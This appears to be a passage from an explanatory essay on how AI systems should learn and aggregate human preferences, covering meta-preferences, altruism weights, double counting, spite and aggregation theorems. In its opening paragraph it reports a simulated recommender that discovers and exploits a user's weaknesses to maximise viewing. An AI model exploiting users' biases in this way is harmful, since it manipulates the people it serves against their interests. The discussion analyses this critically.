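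Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values, and that it should learn values directly rather than learn biases and use them to infer values from behaviour. *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases* (Armstrong, 2022) extends this advice to AIs of every level of power and alignment. Gorman and Armstrong's simulation supports only part of it. Among the recommenders that maximised viewing, the one that at first knew only the user's tastes did the least harm. But it gradually discovered the user's weaknesses by observing which videos the user finished, and its choices got worse. Withholding information about biases from a system therefore delays their exploitation, while giving the system a better goal removes the incentive to exploit them. It is also unclear how an AI could learn values directly, since interpreting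 either behaviour or survey answers requires some model of how people err.

### Preferences about one's own preferences

What people want to want may offer some guidance. Gorman and Armstrong call such wishes meta-preferences. For example, a person may want their moral values to take priority over their tastes, or want to be rid of unconscious prejudices. If Ana wishes she didn't crave doughnuts, her wish gives an AI a reason to help her resist them that doesn't depend on a theory of rationality. If she is content to be cautious about losses, the AI has a reason to accept her refusal of the coin toss.

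Bernheim and Rangel doubt that this can settle every conflict. Suppose an AI asks Ana in the evening whether it should follow her evening choices or her lunchtime ones. She will probably favour the evening ones, but she is answering in advance, as she was when she ordered the salad. If it asks her in front of the doughnuts, she may say the opposite. The AI could ask which of these answers to follow, but that question has the same problem, and so does every later one. The wording matters too. Ana might agree that she wants to stop letting fear decide for her, yet deny that she wants to be more reckless with money.

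Meta-preferences are more useful when they stay the same over time and across different wordings. An AI that relies on this consistency is still making a normative assumption, but Ana would probably share it.

### Inferring values from other values

An AI can also check whether a preference makes sense given the person's other values. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, observes that people value many things only as a means to something else, so an observer can predict values that a person has never shown in their behaviour. For example, almost anyone would want to keep scorpions out of their bedroom, and an observer can infer this from their concern for their health.

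The method models a person's beliefs about what causes what. In de Font-Reaulx's main example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination. Using standard IRL, we might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. If we also model her beliefs, we can infer that she wants to avoid the flu and thinks the vaccine will help. If having the flu would lower her utility by 100, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%, the vaccine is worth 0.06 × 100 = 6 to her. If she came to believe that it had no effect, it would be worth nothing to her, although she would dislike the flu just as much.

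This gives an analyst a way to recognise one type of mistake. Ana enters the competition because she wants the prize and has a false belief about her chances, so an AI could correct the belief and keep the wish. The method helps less with the doughnut, because she values both pleasure and health, and it doesn't settle how much weight each should have at lunchtime. It also can't show that her dislike of losses is a mistake if she dislikes them for their own sake. De Font-Reaulx sets out a formula for calculating values in this way but has not tested it on people. The method also assumes that a person's values fit together rationally, which biases can disrupt.

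An AI that knows a preference rests on a false belief must still decide whether to help satisfy it. De Font-Reaulx describes a person who values smoking only because they wrongly believe that it hardly affects their health, and leaves open whether an AI should help them smoke. Telling them the facts first would respect both their wish and their interests, but if they don't believe the facts, the AI has to choose between the two.

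## Whether care for others should count when preferences are added up

An AI that manages Ana's money should usually respect her care for Ben, even when it costs her money. An AI that serves both of them also has to weigh her preferences against his. Governments face the same problem when they choose policies, and so do developers who train one chatbot on the ratings of thousands of people.

Suppose a policy would make Ana 12 units worse off and Ben 10 units better off, where a unit means the same for both. Their own interests add up to −2, so the policy does more harm than good. But Ana has an altruism weight of 0.5 towards Ben, so his gain is worth 5 to her and her full preference is −12 + 5 = −7. Adding Ben's 10 gives 3, and the policy now looks worthwhile. Counting Ana's concern for Ben has helped to justify a policy that harms her and that she still opposes.

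| What counts | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own interests only | −12 | 10 | −2 |
| Ana's care for Ben (weight 0.5) | −7 | 10 | 3 |
| Equal care on both sides (0.5 each) | −7 | 4 | −3 |
| Ana's care for Ben, if her weight were 2 | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Counting Ana's care in effect gives Ben's interests one and a half times the weight of hers. When Ben cares about Ana just as much, both get the extra weight, and the total is one and a half times the original −2. Care of this kind can therefore change the verdict only if some people receive more of it than others. Someone with 20 friends who each care about them with a weight of 0.5 would count 11 times as much as someone nobody cares about.

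### Counting the same benefit twice

The economist Paul Milgrom argued in 1993 that cost-benefit studies should leave such care out, because including it would count Ben's gain twice, through his own preferences and through Ana's. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin had made a similar objection in the 1970s. He distinguished personal preferences, which are about what one gets oneself, from external preferences, which are about what other people get.

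In Dworkin's example, a town has to choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and many people who never swim favour the pool because they admire athletes. If the admirers' preferences count, each swimmer benefits from their admiration as well as from his or her own wish to swim. People then do better when others like or respect them, although adding up preferences was meant to treat everyone as equals. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that this counts nobody twice, because the swimmer and the admirer each have their own preference, and an official who ignored the admirer's would be counting the admirer as less than one person.

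In *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, Bergstrom (2004) gives a more practical reason to worry. Alice and Bob share a home and could rent a larger one with a study for her and a lounge for him. Each would pay $100 a month for their own extra room and $50 for the other to have one, and the extra rent is $250. These amounts total $300, which favors moving. But if they split the rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100 to them. Each loses $25 and minds the other's loss half as much as their own, so each is $37.50 worse off. The total included the pleasure each takes in the other's room but not their displeasure at the other's rent.

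Ana and Ben's policy has the same flaw if the units are money. Suppose Ben offers to compensate Ana for her $7 loss. Each dollar he pays is worth only 50 cents to her, because she also minds his losing it. He would have to pay her $14, but he gains only $10 from the policy. No payment could satisfy both of them, even though their full preferences add up to $3.

The amounts at stake can be large. Bergstrom cites a survey by Kip Viscusi and colleagues in Greensboro, North Carolina, in which respondents said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone.

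### Wanting what others want, or what seems good for them

Bergstrom's argument applies to "pure" altruists, who want other people to have whatever those people want. *On Misrepresentation of Altruistic Preferences in Discrete-Choice Experiments* (Johansson and Kriström, 2021) contrasts them with paternalistic altruists, who care about one part of another person's life, such as health, regardless of what that person prefers.

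The difference can reverse the decision about the larger home. Suppose Alice likes Bob to have a lounge but doesn't care what he spends on it, and he feels the same about her study. Moving is then worth $100 + $50 − $125 = $25 to each of them. Both want to move, although each would pay $25 more than their own room is worth to them. The $300 total gave the wrong answer for pure altruists, but here it correctly predicts what Alice and Bob would choose.

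Bergstrom proves that for pure altruists, counting only their own interests is often enough. If a project's cost can be shared so that somebody gains and nobody loses, judged by their own interests alone, then altruists will welcome that arrangement too, provided nobody is spiteful. The reverse is not always true. In the last row of the table, Ana puts a weight of 2 on Ben's interests, as a parent might on a child's. Both want the policy, even though their own interests add up to −2.

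Bergstrom shows that counting only people's own interests still correctly identifies whether a small change is an improvement if, at the start, no gift of money alone would please everybody. The proof also needs some technical assumptions about the shape of preferences and costs. A parent with a weight of 2 doesn't meet the starting condition, because she would already be happy to give her child money without any policy. Once she has given so much that another dollar matters as much to her as to the child, the conflict disappears for small projects.

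Anyone who asks altruists what they want must also tell them what other people will pay. Johansson and Kriström calculate how a pure altruist would vote on an environmental improvement that is worth 198 to her for her own sake, when she and one other person must pay the same charge. If the improvement is worth 394 to the other person, she will vote for a charge of up to about 264, because the other person would gain much more than they pay. If it is worth only 132 to the other person, she will vote for a charge of up to only about 159. An analyst who took either 264 or 159 as the value of the improvement to her would be wrong.

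Johansson and Kriström propose telling the respondent that everyone else will pay exactly what the improvement is worth to them. The others then gain nothing overall, so she has no reason to offer more on their behalf. But this requires an open question about how much she would pay, and people can answer such questions strategically.

### Reasons to count care

The economist Michael Hanemann disputed Milgrom's conclusion, arguing that a value based on altruism is as legitimate as any other. An analyst who doesn't ask why Ana wants a garden has no obvious justification for asking why she wants Ben to have one. An analyst who ignores all her preferences about other people is treating her as if she were selfish.

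The example of the parent in the table gives another argument for counting care for others. A planner who counts only people's own interests would refuse a policy that everyone affected wants, including the person who pays for it, and it is hard to say whom that refusal would help.

Double counting is also impossible when the beneficiary's own preferences are not in the sum. Bergstrom discusses surveys that ask what households would pay for a larger population of whooping cranes. The cranes' own preferences are not counted, and many people value the cranes without expecting to see one, so the birds would count for very little if an analyst considered only people's own use of them. An AI that adds up only its users' preferences likewise leaves out everyone else's, so counting its users' care for outsiders may be the only thing that keeps it from harming them. Outsiders whom no user cares about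 would still be poorly protected.

### Spite, envy and pride

If kindness counts in full, consistency seems to require counting spite too. Suppose a measure would leave Ben worse off by 10 and give nobody anything, and three neighbours each have an altruism weight of −0.4 towards him. Each neighbour values his loss at 4, so the full preferences add up to −10 + 12 = 2, and a planner who counts them would harm Ben only because his neighbours enjoy it. With enough neighbours, even very weak spite would produce the same result.

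John Harsanyi, one of the main defenders of adding up preferences, excluded those based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even when a person holds them after full reflection. He argued, in an essay that Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, that we count other people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help them hurt another. He still counted a spiteful person's other preferences.

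Harsanyi's rule still counts kindness, so the double counting remains. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues for ignoring both kindness and malice where they go beyond a person's own welfare. If Ben's success makes Ana happier, her happiness counts, but any further wish for him to do well does not. This treats kindness and malice alike, but an analyst would have to separate Ana's pleasure at Ben's success from her concern for him. The neighbours' malicious pleasure would also still count, because it is part of their own welfare.

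To exclude spite, an analyst has to recognise it. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* distinguishes spite from the willingness to punish people who break social norms, although both involve paying to make someone worse off. Support for a tax on the rich, like a refusal in the ultimatum game, may come from envy or from a sincere view about fairness, and an analyst who tried to filter out the envy might filter out the view about fairness too.

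The computer scientist Stuart Russell takes up the problem for AI in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He follows Harsanyi in thinking that machines should give no weight to a wish that others suffer. He then adds envy and its counterpart, pride, which is pleasure at being ahead:

value = own wellbeing + care × other's wellbeing − envy × (other's − own) + pride × (own − other's)

Collecting the terms gives

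value = (1 + envy + pride) × own wellbeing + (care − envy − pride) × other's wellbeing

Suppose Ana's care for Ben is 0.2, her envy is 0.3 and her pride is 0.1. The weight she puts on his wellbeing is then 0.2 − 0.3 − 0.1 = −0.2, so her choices look spiteful even though she has some goodwill towards him. An AI that set every negative weight to zero would therefore remove envy and pride along with malice. Russell finds envy and pride harder to dismiss than malice, because much of what people want, including many of their purchases, is about how they compare with others. But counting them is also a problem, since an AI can't put everybody ahead of everybody else.

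### Two theorems that pull in opposite directions

In *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, Mori (2026) bases a proof on a principle called individual sovereignty: when two options differ only in what happens to one person, society should rank them as that person does. Suppose a motorcycle is worth 2 to Ben, but his having one is worth −3 to Ana, who thinks motorcycles are reckless. Their full preferences add up to −1, so a planner who counted them would forbid the motorcycle, while one who followed individual sovereignty would let Ben have it.

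Mori proves that a society that follows this principle, and handles risk consistently, must rank every option by a weighted sum of people's own interests. The argument is roughly that society has to treat the motorcycle as a gain for Ben whatever happens to everyone else. Because the principle also covers gambles, the size of that gain can't depend on what others have. Ana's disapproval therefore still can't count when a decision affects several people at once. Other people's concern can influence only how much weight each person gets.

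That still allows double counting. Counting Ana's kindness gave a total of −12 + 1.5 × 10 = 3, which is a weighted sum of own interests in which Ben's have a weight of 1.5. The theorem excludes her opinion of motorcycles from the total but allows her affection for Ben to increase his weight.

Mori also proposes a way to set the weights for three or more people, if each of them cares at least slightly about everyone and respects what the others want for themselves. The ratio of society's weights for any two people is the geometric mean of the ratios everybody would give them. Suppose Ana counts a gain to Ben as half as important as the same gain to herself, Ben counts his own gains as twice as important as hers, and Cara treats them equally. The geometric mean of ½, 2 and 1 is 1, so the policy that leaves Ana 12 worse off and Ben 10 better off still scores −2. But if Ben counts his own gains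 as eight times as important as Ana's, the mean rises to about 1.6, and the policy scores about 4. Ben can therefore get his way by caring less about Ana, as he also can when full preferences are added up.

Mori acknowledges a more serious problem, that society inherits people's prejudices. If many people give little weight to an ethnic group or a social class, the rule will too, and it will give more weight to people with large families or many friends. Mori suggests this may be a reason to have courts and constitutions that do not simply follow people's preferences.

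The rule can also reject something that everyone wants. Suppose a change makes Ana worse off by 11 and Ben and Cara better off by 10 each. Ana cares about all three equally, so she values the change at −11 + 10 + 10 = 9. Ben and Cara each care about Ana as much as themselves but give each other a weight of one eighth, so they each value it at −11 + 10 + 1.25 = 0.25. All three are in favour, but the geometric mean of the weights is 1 for Ana and ½ each for Ben and Cara, so the change scores −11 + 5 + 5 = −1 and the rule rejects it.

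Eden and Piacquadio (2025), in *The Ethical Mirror*, start from the opposite requirement, that society must prefer whatever everyone prefers all things considered. They prove that society's ranking must then closely match people's ethical views. For example, how much people dislike income inequality among strangers tightly limits how much society can dislike it. In Mori's summary, people's preferences about their own consumption have almost no influence.

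This can happen because small concerns add up. If Ben lives in a country of a million people, and each of the others gives his income a thousandth of the weight he gives it, their combined concern is about 1,000 times his own. If they also think they know better than he does how he should live, society's preferences have to match that opinion. Eden and Piacquadio describe this as a new rationale for paternalism, but it could equally be a reason to doubt the requirement.

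An AI designed for a large group therefore can't always both follow unanimous preferences and leave people's private lives to them. Its designer has to accept either that it may interfere in people's private lives on behalf of a public that disapproves of them, or that it will sometimes refuse what everyone wants.

Mori's theorem has two limits that matter in practice. It assumes that how much people care about their own outcome doesn't depend on what others get, so it doesn't cover people who feel the envy or guilt that Fehr and Schmidt describe. The principle also doesn't constrain anything when nobody's situation can change alone. If three people share out three houses, Ana can't get a different house unless someone else moves, so no decision affects only her. Her choices also don't reveal whether she wants a house for herself or wants Ben to have the other one. If there is a fourth, empty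 house, the principle applies again, because people can then move one at a time.

Weights can depend on how satisfied people are with their lives rather than on who likes whom. In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) asked a representative sample of 2,068 people in the UK how society should weigh improvements in the lives of more and less satisfied people. The median answer corresponds roughly to adding up the square roots of people's life satisfaction. On a scale from 0 to 10, a small improvement for someone at 2 would count about twice as much as the same improvement for someone at 8. This approach uses the public's concern for others without giving anybody extra weight for being popular. But it relies on the public's judgement, and a majority could hold views about inequality that the least satisfied would reject.

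### Serving an operator and serving society

In practice, most AI systems act for whoever runs them. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it pursues society's goals, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. They describe a developer, Mark, whose recommendation system keeps people on a social network but increases political polarisation. The system fails society whether or not Mark cares about this harm to others. If he does care, it fails him too, and if he doesn't, it has done what he wanted.

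Direct alignment therefore protects other people only as far as the operator is altruistic, and moderate altruism gives them limited protection. Suppose Ana's AI could take an action that leaves her 6 better off and Ben 10 worse off. With an altruism weight of 0.5, she values this at 6 − 5 = 1, so an AI that represents her values perfectly will take the action, causing a net loss of 4. The AI would refrain only if her weight were above 0.6.

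Korinek and Balwit accept that, in theory, society could solve the problem by relying on perfectly altruistic operators, who would give everyone's interests the same weight as their own. But such an operator would have to know what everyone wants. If they were wrong, or if society changed its mind, the supposed altruist would become a dictator, and without a democratic process nobody could correct them. Good intentions would not prevent this, because an operator who is sure of serving everyone has little reason to stop.

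Korinek and Balwit therefore favour rules, including bans, minimum standards and taxes on harm. A tax can count the harm twice if the operator already cares about the people harmed. Suppose an activity earns Ana, the operator, 12 and costs Ben 10, so it is worth doing overall. If Ana pays the government a tax of 10 and Ben's loss bothers her as much as losing 5 herself, she is left with 12 − 10 − 5 = −3 and gives up the activity. If the 10 goes to Ben instead, he loses nothing overall, so Ana is left with 12 − 10 = 2 and carries on. Korinek and Balwit mention compensating the people harmed as one use of the revenue, and avoiding this double counting is another reason to do so.

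Korinek and Balwit also want some rules to apply directly to AI systems. Rules for operators are enough only if operators obey them and the systems do what their operators intend. Direct rules can also be easier to enforce. It was hard to establish whether individual loan officers were biased, but an inspector can test a lending algorithm. Such rules can't cover everything, because people disagree about a great deal. Korinek and Balwit would require an AI to follow society's preferences only where there is broad agreement, for instance that saving lives is good, and would accept that other choices will remain open or disputed.

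### Which preferences the developer has collected

All these arguments assume that the analyst knows which kind of preference they are adding up. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) separates three kinds that developers often confuse. Welfare preferences concern a person's own wellbeing. All-things-considered preferences also include the person's concern for others and their moral views. Elicited preferences are whatever people expressed in answer to whichever question the developer asked.

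Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can reproduce copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Adding up their answers gives a reasonable estimate of their immediate enjoyment, but it doesn't measure whether they think the chatbot should reproduce the stories, and it leaves out the writers. The double-counting objection is a reason to collect welfare preferences, but then the developer has to include everyone affected, because users' answers won't reflect their concern for anyone left out. The developer could collect overall judgements instead, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a majority should always decide. They suggest that copyright holders might have a veto, or that raters should come from the groups most exposed to a given harm, who tend to know more about it.

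They also doubt that an AI should take even one person's concern for others at face value. Many social norms are oppressive and can lead people to want things that are against their own interests. A woman whose family taught her always to put her brothers first may have a high altruism weight, and an AI that counted it in full would give the brothers still more. But ignoring it would overrule what she says she wants, which risks paternalism just as correcting her biases does.

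Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that AI systems follow standards that suit their role and that the people affected could agree on. A good assistant learns what its user wants but also respects other people. If an angry user wants to hurt someone, the assistant might try to talk the user out of it, and might refuse if asked to do the harm itself. Such an assistant can turn down Ana's request to ruin Ben's evening without first working out whether her altruism weight is −0.5 or whether spite should count in the sum.
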